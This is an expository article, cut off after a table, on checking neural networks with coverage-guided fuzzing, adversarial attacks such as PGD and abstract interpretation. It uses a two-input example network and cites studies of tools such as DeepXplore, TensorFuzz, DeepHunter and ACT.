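# Testing and verifying neural networks and language models with fuzzing and abstract interpretation

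## Networks, properties and the two ways of checking them

Testing and verification of neural networks is the part of software engineering that checks whether a trained network behaves as its designers require. A neural network is a program whose numbers are learned from examples, so nobody can tell what it will do by reading it like ordinary code. The usual check is to run the network on examples kept back from training and count the mistakes. This count covers only those examples. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that the inputs left out can be ones the network will often receive in use.

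Testing is not enough for some uses. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because the networks' inputs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many other encounters between any two simulated ones.

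Two methods from software engineering go further. Coverage-guided fuzzing repeatedly mutates inputs, keeps those that make the network behave in new ways, and looks for one that makes it break a stated requirement. Abstract interpretation runs the network on a description of a whole set of inputs and computes bounds on all the outputs the set can produce. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in the set. Some tools include both methods, such as ACT (Abstract Constraint Transformation), an open-source tool from the University of New South Wales. ACT entered the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

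### What a network computes

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The inputs might be the brightness values of an image's pixels, or speeds and angles from sensors. In a feed-forward network they pass through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. If $V_i$ is the list of values in layer $i$, $W_i$ the table of weights and $B_i$ the list of constants, the rule is

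$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and a ReLU neuron is on (active) when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

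For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Verification is difficult because $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

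$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2).$$

The diagonals of the input square cut it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern:

| Triangle | ReLUs that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| right | both | $y = 2x_1$ |
| top | the one on $h_1$ | $y = x_1 + x_2$ |
| bottom | the one on $h_2$ | $y = x_1 - x_2$ |
| left | neither | $y = 0$ |

None of the four expressions can exceed 2 inside the square, and the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so the true maximum of $y$ is 2. The claim "$y \le 1.5$" is therefore false, and "$y \le 2.5$" is true. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, far too many for a table of this kind.

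### Stating a property

Both claims about $y$ are properties. A property, or specification, consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet on all of them. The set of inputs is called the input region and is usually a box, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each input value. Singh and colleagues write $\varphi$ for the region, $\psi$ for the set of acceptable outputs and $f$ for the network, so the question is whether $f(\varphi) \subseteq \psi$. An input inside the region whose output breaks the condition is a violation, or counterexample. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample to "$y \le 1.5$".

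Properties are much weaker claims than "the network is correct". Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that full correctness is out of reach for tasks like recognising cats, because nobody can define such tasks mathematically, which is why people train networks for them. People can still write down particular things that the network should or should not do.

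The most studied of these is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the classification alone. Take an example $x^0$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$, and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the distance by which each input value may move. The network is robust at $x^0$ if

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for all } j \ne c \text{ and all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i,$$

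where $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$. The correct class has to outscore every other class everywhere in the box. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the region is a box in 784 dimensions, which holds slightly brighter and darker copies of the digit along with every pattern of faint noise.

A robustness result means little unless it states the radius. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs and five radii. At the first input, they found a violation within a radius of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. Robustness is also not evidence of accuracy because, as Singh and colleagues remark, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust.

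Other properties depend on the network's task. An ACAS Xu network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, then scores five advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. It must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The score for "clear of conflict" must also stay below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft itself. Monotonicity is a different kind of requirement because checking it means comparing two runs of the same network. For example, a lender might require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's credit score.

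For networks that predict a quantity, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of robustness that bounds how far the output can move: if $\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \varepsilon$, then $\|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$. Replacing $f(\hat{x})$ with a known correct value turns this into a bound on the prediction error.

The collision-avoidance requirements are global properties, which cover every situation of a certain kind, whereas local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one example. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but Singh and colleagues point out that they are hard to formulate for images and text, where a single input value has no clear meaning. For example, the brightness of one pixel is not meaningful to an engineer in the way that the distance to the intruder is.

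A requirement can be wrong even when the inputs are meaningful. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the networks. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Albarghouthi argues that specification is harder than verification.

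### Properties as files

Most verifiers read a property in a standard format, VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file in the ONNX format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the current version its first formal grammar and semantics. Apart from a line with the version number, the property "$y \le 1.5$" for the two-input network looks like this:

```
(declare-network toy
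  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0]  1.5))
```

The last line asserts the opposite of the property because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier decides whether some input makes all the assertions true together. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the property is false; otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. Replacing 1.5 with 2.5 makes the query above unsatisfiable.

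The tester has to do this negation by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the format's weaknesses. Mistakes are easy to make. If the last line were `(<= Y[0] 1.5)`, the harmless input (0, 0) would satisfy the query and the verifier would report a false violation. For local robustness, the negation is a list of alternatives, one for each incorrect class, and it holds if any of those classes scores at least as high as the correct one.

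Version 1.0 was limited to a single network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 lets a file declare several networks and mark two of them as the same, which is necessary for expressing monotonicity. The word `real` in the declarations permits the verifier to treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Roy and colleagues warn that the result may be unsound, because computers run the network with rounding.

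### Violated, proved or unknown

A check can find a violation, prove that none exists, or stop without an answer. Katz and colleagues got all three results with Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to handle ReLUs. They proved the property about the score of a distant, slow intruder for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. For another property, which limits the advice that may follow a "weak left" advisory, they found a violation that matched a discrepancy already seen in simulation.

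A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property. Katz and colleagues also require that every violation a sound method reports be real. In practice, a false report of a violation does less harm than a false proof because it is easier to check. Anyone can run the reported input through the network and look at the output. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of neural network verifiers, awards 10 points for a correct proof or violation and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect result.

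Fuzzing can return "violated" or "unknown", but never "proved". On the two-input network, it quickly refutes "$y \le 1.5$", since about one random test in seven violates it. The claim "$y \le 1.99$" is also false, but only about one random test in 400 violates it, so there is about a 78% chance that a hundred such tests all pass. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the share of violating tests can be far smaller.

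Abstract interpretation has the opposite limitation, since it can answer "proved" or "unknown". For example, a calculation that establishes only that $y \le 4$ is correct but cannot prove that $y \le 2.5$, even though that is also true. Singh and colleagues describe the state-of-the-art verifiers as incomplete in general for this reason. Splitting the input region into smaller cases can settle such properties, but it takes more time. Reluplex, which aims to decide every such query, still timed out on one network when checking that a large vertical separation never leads to advice for a strong turn.

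A tester also has a third tool, the adversarial attack, which searches for violations by optimisation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it central to both attack and defence. In slightly simplified notation, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

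Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets closer to breaking the condition. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each input value. The function sgn keeps only the signs, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the input region.

On the two-input network the loss can be $y$ itself. Starting from (0.2, 0.1) with steps of 0.3, PGD moves $x_1$ to 0.5 and then 0.8, where $y = 1.6$ violates "$y \le 1.5$". The third step would take $x_1$ to 1.1, but clipping returns it to 1, where $y$ reaches its maximum of 2. From (−0.5, 0.1) PGD doesn't move, because both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. The same is true on a quarter of the square, so a tester restarts PGD from many random points. Mądry and colleagues did so up to 100,000 times per image and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They took this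 as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They also conceded that isolated, much worse points could exist without PGD finding them, so a failed attack, like a fuzzing run that finds nothing, does not prove that the property holds.

### Where the two methods come from

Fuzzing began in the autumn of 1988, when Barton Miller logged on to a university computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm in Madison, Wisconsin, and stray characters caused by the rain crashed ordinary Unix programs. Miller (2008), in *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, recounts turning this into a student project and choosing the word "fuzz" to evoke random, unstructured data. Two of the three groups that tried the project crashed nothing, but the third crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the programs on the Unix versions tested, as Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989)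 reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Later, in 2007, Tavis Ormandy used coverage to guide fuzzing, measuring which blocks of code each test file executed and using the best files as starting points. AFL++'s *Historical Notes* credit his work as the chief inspiration for American Fuzzy Lop, the fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013, which keeps a mutated file whenever it triggers a new transition in the code under test. A feed-forward network runs much the same code for every input, so *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted the idea by measuring the activations inside the network instead. Fuzzing the code of deep-learning libraries, as Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, is a different activity, as is using language models to fuzz ordinary software, because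 both look for faults in conventional code.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, the older of the two methods, in 1977 as a way to learn facts about all possible runs of a program without executing each one. The analysis replaces exact values with descriptions, such as the sign of each number. If it keeps only signs, the product of two negative numbers is certainly positive, but the sum of a negative and a positive number could have any sign, so the result is recorded as unknown. The analysis may lose detail, but its conclusions can serve as proofs because it never rules out anything that can really happen. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 prompted the first large-scale automated use of the method on real software. Neural networks are structured differently from ordinary programs. Singh and colleagues note that they contain very many nonlinear steps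 and typically no loops. The descriptions that had worked for ordinary code suited them poorly, so researchers designed new ones.

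## Searching for violations with coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer picks inputs to mutate from a pool called the seed corpus. The pool starts with a few ordinary inputs and grows as the fuzzer adds some of the mutated ones. The fuzzer can mutate these again, so a series of small changes can lead to inputs that a single random draw would almost never produce.

### The loop step by step

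Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the classical loop for fuzzing a neural network before describing the faster version that they built into ACT. The fuzzer repeats seven steps until time runs out:

1. Choose a seed. Every input in the corpus has an energy, a score for how useful it has been, and the fuzzer picks input $b$ with probability $e_b / \sum_j e_j$.
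2. Mutate the seed by taking a step of size $\eta$ in some direction, which can be random noise or the sign of a gradient.
3. Clip the result into the input region by moving any value that has left its bounds back to the nearest bound.
4. Run the network on the result and record the activation (the output value) of each neuron.
5. Measure coverage. Set $q = 1$ if the input produces behaviour that no earlier input produced, and $q = 0$ otherwise.
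6. Check the property. Set $v = 1$ if the output breaks the condition, and $v = 0$ otherwise.
7. Keep the input if $q$ or $v$ is 1, and give it the energy $e = \alpha q + \beta v$. Otherwise discard it.

The fuzzer also saves every violation in a separate list. ACT sets $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 100$, so it returns to a violating input ten times as often as to one that only added coverage. The clipping in step 3 matters because an input outside the region cannot refute the property.

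Suppose the fuzzer tests the property "$y \le 1.5$" on the two-input network from the previous section. The only seed is (0.2, 0.1), where $y = 0.4$. Both ReLUs are on, so $y = 2x_1$ and the signs of the gradient are (1, 0). A step of 0.5 leads to (0.7, 0.1), where $y = 1.4$. This isn't a violation, but the fuzzer keeps the input with energy 10 because it turns on both ReLUs and the coverage record is still empty. If the original seed has energy 1, the fuzzer picks the new input next with probability 10/11. Another step of 0.5 from the new input gives (1.2, 0.1), which the fuzzer clips to (1, 0.1). There $y = 2$, which violates the property.

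PGD would have taken the same two steps. The corpus helps at starting points such as (−0.5, 0.1), where the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. Random noise might shift this input to (−0.1, 0.3), which turns on the ReLU on $h_1$. The output there is only 0.2, far from a violation, but the fuzzer still keeps the new input if no earlier one has turned on that ReLU. The gradient at the new input is nonzero.

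### What counts as new behaviour

Step 5 needs a definition of new behaviour, and a record of which code runs will not do. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed all of the code every time, yet they never activated more than about a third of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated above a threshold $t$. For a set of neurons $N$ and a set of test inputs $T$,

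$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. *DeepXplore* uses lower thresholds elsewhere, and according to *TensorFuzz*, 25 random images cover close to 100% of the neurons in another MNIST classifier.

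Neuron coverage stops guiding the search once the fuzzer has covered the neurons that are easy to activate. On the two-input network, a gradient step of 0.5 from (−0.1, 0.3) leads to (0.4, 0.8), where $y = 1.2$. One more step would reach a violation at (0.9, 1), where $y = 1.9$. But the fuzzer discards (0.4, 0.8) because the only ReLU that this input activates was already covered.

A finer measure would keep it. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divide that range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$. Their k-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all these sections that the test inputs have hit:

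$$\mathrm{KMNCov}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S^n_i : \mathrm{out}(n, x) \in S^n_i \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k \times |N|}.$$

Suppose the ReLU on $h_1$ outputs values from 0 to 2 on the training data and $k = 4$. Its output is 0.2 at (−0.1, 0.3) and 1.2 at (0.4, 0.8), so the step moves the output from the first of the four sections to the third. The fuzzer keeps the new input and can continue from it to the violation.

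Ma and colleagues also define neuron boundary coverage, which counts the neurons that go below or above their training range. Ordinary test sets rarely push neurons outside these ranges. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) found that the test sets of four image collections covered 62% to 77% of the sections inside the training ranges, but only 2% to 4% of the regions outside. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines another criterion, for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair if both neurons change sign between the inputs while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This criterion requires many more tests than neuron coverage.

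TensorFuzz compares whole sets of activations instead of counting neurons. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations for input $x$, and $A$ the lists already on record. The input counts as new if

$$\min_{a' \in A} \|a(x) - a'\|_2 > L,$$

meaning that its nearest neighbour on record is more than a distance $L$ away. Without the distance $L$ the test would be useless, because almost every input produces a slightly different list. On the two-input network the lists at (−0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) are (0.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), exactly 1 apart, so any $L$ below 1 keeps the second input. The tool finds neighbours with a fast approximate search and often needs only the class scores or the layer before them. It also works for architectures that have no ReLUs.

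Surprise adequacy uses the training data as its reference, on the theory that a network is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, give two versions. The distance-based one is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a) - a(x_b)\|}.$$

Here $x_a$ is the training example whose activations are nearest to those of $x$, among the examples that the network puts in the same class as $x$, and $x_b$ is the example nearest to $x_a$ in any other class. If $x$ lies 3 units from $x_a$, and $x_a$ lies 6 units from $x_b$, the surprise is 0.5. A higher value means that the input is further from its own class, relative to the gap between classes. This measure doesn't apply to a network without classes, such as one that outputs a steering angle. The likelihood-based version does, and is defined as $\mathrm{LSA}(x)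 = -\log \hat f(x)$, where $\hat f$ estimates the density of training examples around $x$'s activations.

To turn surprise into coverage, Kim and colleagues divide the range from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into $n$ equal buckets and count the share that the test set fills:

$$\mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{|\{i : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in (U\tfrac{i-1}{n}, U\tfrac{i}{n}] \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{n}.$$

The upper bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a network that classifies animals, but it would be a poor test. Vekariya and colleagues use a simpler rule in a fuzzer, keeping a mutated input if it is more surprising than its parent. They also use latent space class dispersion, the distance between an input's activations in a late layer and the average activations for its class.

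The choice of criterion affects the running time far more than the result. Vekariya and colleagues tried seven criteria, each with three ways of choosing seeds, on four image collections. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 15,000 iterations took six and a half days with k-multisection coverage ($k = 1500$), 40 hours with neuron coverage and about two hours with class dispersion. Fuzzing for class dispersion covered 79.8% of the k-multisection sections, while fuzzing for k-multisection coverage itself covered 75.8%. On this evidence, a tester with a large image classifier has little reason to use the slower criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the wider literature, including work on recurrent networks.

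### Recognising a wrong output

Fuzzing a neural network requires a test oracle, a rule for telling wrong outputs from right ones, because coverage cannot show that an output is wrong. A fuzzer for ordinary software can watch for crashes, but a neural network returns numbers for almost any input, and wrong numbers look just like right ones.

A written property is the most exact oracle because the fuzzer only has to check its condition on each output. But someone has to write the property first, and two other oracles don't need a written property.

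Pei and colleagues used disagreement between networks. They collected three networks for each of five tasks, including digit recognition, steering a car and detecting malicious files. DeepXplore starts from a seed that all the networks for a task put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ at random and changes the input by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

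where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first term holds the other networks to their answer, and the second drives $F_j$ away from it. The third raises the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. DeepXplore has no growing corpus, so it is closer to PGD than to a fuzzer, but later fuzzers took over its idea of coverage.

With 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original road image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

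Pei and colleagues also tested whether the coverage term helps. In three pairs of runs on MNIST, they found 734 to 871 disagreements without it ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and 658 to 776 with it ($\lambda_2 = 1$). The images from the runs with coverage lay 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. Distance from the seed is only a rough measure of diversity, since the images could all move far in the same direction. But they are surely right that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality, because tiny changes to an image that causes one disagreement produce many more with the same root cause.

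Using disagreement as an oracle requires at least two networks for the same task and misses every mistake that they all make. It also doesn't show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues used a majority vote. Very similar networks seldom disagree. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by a single example, DeepXplore found no input that they classified differently within 1,000 steps.

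*TensorFuzz* applied the same oracle to a network with 32-bit numbers and a copy of it with 16-bit numbers. Developers make such copies to save memory and time. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Searching within a perturbation radius of 0.4 around the images, the fuzzer found disagreements for about 70% of the images it tried. A random search with the same number of mutations found none.

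The tool's other main experiment searched a single digit classifier for outputs that were "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. The developers had deliberately built an unsafe calculation into the classifier, and no MNIST image triggered it. The fuzzer found a NaN in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. Gradients help little in finding such faults, because nothing measures how close an ordinary number is to being NaN. In a third experiment, on a small network that generated text character by character, 24 hours of fuzzing produced six of ten banned words, compared with one for random search.

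A transformation that should leave the answer unchanged can also serve as an oracle, an approach known as metamorphic testing. For example, a network that recognises a stop sign should still recognise it when the picture is a little brighter. DeepHunter, first described in *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), mutates images with eight such transformations and limits how many pixels change and by how much. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in the published version, *DeepHunter*, that criteria based on unusually high or low activations helped the fuzzer catch defects that appear when developers reduce a network's numerical precision.

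The limits on change are meant to prevent transformations strong enough to alter the correct answer. For example, nobody could tell what digit a heavily blurred 6 was. Vekariya and colleagues dropped the limits because they would rule out fog, rain and motion blur, which a car's camera does encounter. Their fuzzer produced more than 1.5 million misclassified images, including a street-number 6 that the network read as a 5 after a change of contrast. Retraining on such images raised the networks' average accuracy on other fuzzed images from about 3% to 80%, and the choice of coverage criterion made little difference. However, few of the images would count as counterexamples to a local robustness property. Fog, for example, changes most pixels by more than a typical perturbation radius allows, so the image lies outside the box of inputs that the property covers.

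### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer can neglect most of its seeds without the tester noticing. TensorFuzz prefers recently added inputs, on the theory that they are the likeliest to lead to more new coverage. DeepHunter favours inputs that it has mutated less often. If it has mutated seed $s$ a total of $g(s)$ times, its probability of selecting the seed is

$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - g(s)/\gamma & \text{if } g(s) < (1 - p_{\min})\,\gamma, \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

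The constant $\gamma$ controls how fast the probability falls, and $p_{\min}$ keeps it above zero.

Vekariya and colleagues gave both strategies every correctly classified test image as a seed and counted how many seeds led to at least one misclassification. On average, 7% did with TensorFuzz's strategy and 65% with DeepHunter's. DeepHunter keeps its count for each mutated image separately, so the descendants of one original can still take up much of the time. Vekariya and colleagues' own strategy, Equalized Sampling, counts mutations per original seed and skips a seed after 100, which raised the average to 78%. The gain varied a lot and was small on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where Equalized Sampling reached 48.8% and DeepHunter's strategy 48.1%.

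This figure matters to a tester who wants to know which of many images are fragile, but not to one who needs only a single counterexample to a property.

### ACT's batch fuzzer

The classical fuzzing loop mutates and tests inputs one at a time. This leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity unused, because the processor can run a network on a hundred inputs in not much more time than on one. Zhang and Sui rebuilt the whole loop to work on many properties at once.

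They do this by adding a layer at each end of the network. The first layer stores the property's lower and upper bounds and clips each input to them. The last layer checks the condition on the output and returns yes or no. Neither layer has trainable parameters, and the network between them is unchanged. Each of the $B$ rows in a batch is an input with its own bounds and condition, and a single run of the extended network, called a forward pass, processes all $B$ rows together. The properties can come from VNN-LIB files, but all properties in a batch must concern the same network.

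The corpus and the energies work as in the classical loop, except that the fuzzer draws $B$ seeds at a time and keeps every energy at or above 0.1. It uses neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.1. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image. ACT treats all the outputs of one filter as a single neuron, which counts as activated if the largest absolute value among them exceeds the threshold.

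Each round applies one of three mutation strategies to the whole batch, chosen at random with fixed weights:

| Strategy | Weight | Change to each input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | one or more gradient-sign steps from a random point nearby |
| Boundary | 0.2 | half a step up or down in every input value, at random |
| Random | 0.3 | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step |

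The gradient strategy is PGD, so half of the rounds are adversarial attacks inside a fuzzing loop.

ACT derives the step size from the bounds of the property. In the simpler version, every input value gets the same step, a fraction $s$ of the average distance between lower and upper bounds. In the other version, each value gets its own step,

$$S_{b,d} = s \cdot (u_{b,d} - l_{b,d}),$$

where $l_{b,d}$ and $u_{b,d}$ are the bounds on input value $d$ in row $b$. With $s = 0.1$, ten steps cross the whole range. On the two-input network each range is 2 wide, so the steps of 0.5 in the worked example correspond to $s = 0.25$. The fraction also grows each time the fuzzer returns to the same seed: after $n$ earlier selections it is $1 - (1-s)^{n+1}$, so 0.1 becomes 0.19 and then 0.271.

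Separate steps matter when the ranges differ. For example, a property might allow a distance to vary by 10,000 feet and an angle by 0.2 radians. With $s = 0.1$, a shared step would be about 500, which is reasonable for the distance but would move the angle from one bound to the other every time. Separate steps would be 1,000 feet and 0.02 radians.

Zhang and Sui tested the fuzzer on six image classifiers with 0.9 to 3.8 million parameters and more than 400 robustness properties. They compared it with a one-at-a-time version that used a fixed step of 0.01. The batch results below are for separate step sizes:

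| Benchmark | Candidates per second, one at a time | Candidates per second, batch | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The speed-up is about 34 times on CIFAR-100 and 40 times on TinyImageNet, where the batches held 99 to 199 properties, but only five times on traffic signs, where the batches held 14 or 15.

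Most of the gain comes from batching and little from the new step sizes. At the default setting, separate steps found 2% more violations than a shared step on CIFAR-100 and 9% more on TinyImageNet. The advantage on TinyImageNet grew to 38% at $s = 0.05$ but became a loss at $s = 0.3$. Zhang and Sui also varied the batch size alone, with five runs per setting, and every larger batch clearly beat a batch of one. Beyond ten properties, larger batches found fewer violations per property, because the same minute of fuzzing was spread over more properties.

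Speed does not explain all of the extra violations, though. The one-at-a-time version had a minute for each of the 199 CIFAR-100 properties, so at 15.2 candidates a second it would have generated about 181,000. The batch fuzzer, with a minute for each of the two networks, would have generated about 63,000. So it apparently tried far fewer inputs, and nearly all of them were violations. The shared corpus is a likely reason. ACT draws seeds from all the properties in the batch according to energy, so once a few fragile images start to yield violations, it keeps returning to them. The one-at-a-time version has to spend a full minute on every image, including the robust ones.

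This makes the violation counts hard to interpret. They are counts of inputs, so each slight variant of a known violation adds one to the total. The 61,527 violations on CIFAR-100 may come from most of the 199 properties or from only a few. A tester would want to know which, so the number of properties refuted would be a much better measure.

The comparison also depends on a baseline that Zhang and Sui wrote themselves, because DeepHunter has no official open-source version and nobody has maintained TensorFuzz since 2019. Their baseline runs the network on one input at a time, so it is slower by design than either tool. TensorFuzz mutates inputs and runs them through the network in batches, and DeepHunter also runs its mutated images in batches. Zhang and Sui fairly object that TensorFuzz still handles mutation and coverage outside the fast tensor operations, but the 40-fold speed-up is relative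 to their own baseline.

Some of the baseline's figures are also odd. Zhang and Sui report that it took about 60.1 seconds to find its first violation on each of the three benchmarks, while the batch fuzzer took 1.1 seconds or less. They attribute the delay to the baseline's low speed, but such similar times on very different networks could also mean that the program records its results only when each one-minute run ends. On traffic signs, they give the baseline a total of 19,229 violations, but the lead they report for the batch fuzzer after an hour implies that the baseline found about 40,600.

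Finally, the experiments do not test whether coverage helps, because every version Zhang and Sui ran uses neuron coverage to decide which inputs to keep. On traffic signs, every version reached 100% coverage, after which an input could enter the corpus only by causing a violation. A run with $\alpha = 0$ that kept only violations, like Pei and colleagues' runs with $\lambda_2 = 0$, would show how much of ACT's success is due to coverage and how much to fast batches of PGD.

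## Judging a fuzzing run, including one that finds nothing

A fuzzing run produces a coverage figure and a list of violations, which may be empty. A violation is easy to confirm, but a coverage figure or an empty list is harder to interpret.

### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a measure of how comprehensive a set of tests is. On the two-input network, it reaches its maximum too early to be useful. At the seed (0.2, 0.1), the two ReLUs receive 0.3 and 0.1, so both are on and coverage is 100% before the fuzzer mutates anything. The output there is 0.4, which satisfies "$y \le 1.5$", but about a seventh of the input square violates that property. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) likewise reports finding corner-case behaviour in a network after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

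Early evidence in favour of coverage came from adding adversarial inputs to a test set and watching coverage rise. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, objected that this also makes the test set bigger. With 5,000 images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

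Chen and colleagues then built hundreds of test sets for each of nine networks, all the same size but with different shares of adversarial inputs, to see whether coverage rose with that share. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderate (0.4 or more) in one of 29 combinations of network and attack, and negative in 13. Surprise coverage did better; its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks.

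That result was fragile, though. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper bound on surprise to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for one network and attack fell from 0.71 to −0.86. They knew of no guidance for choosing the bound.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately to see what happened to the tests. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the classification. To each attack they added a penalty for uneven activations within a layer, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 100,000. A larger weight pushes more neurons above the coverage threshold. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of a suite. Eight networks, two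 attacks and four coverage thresholds give 64 correlations per quality:

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

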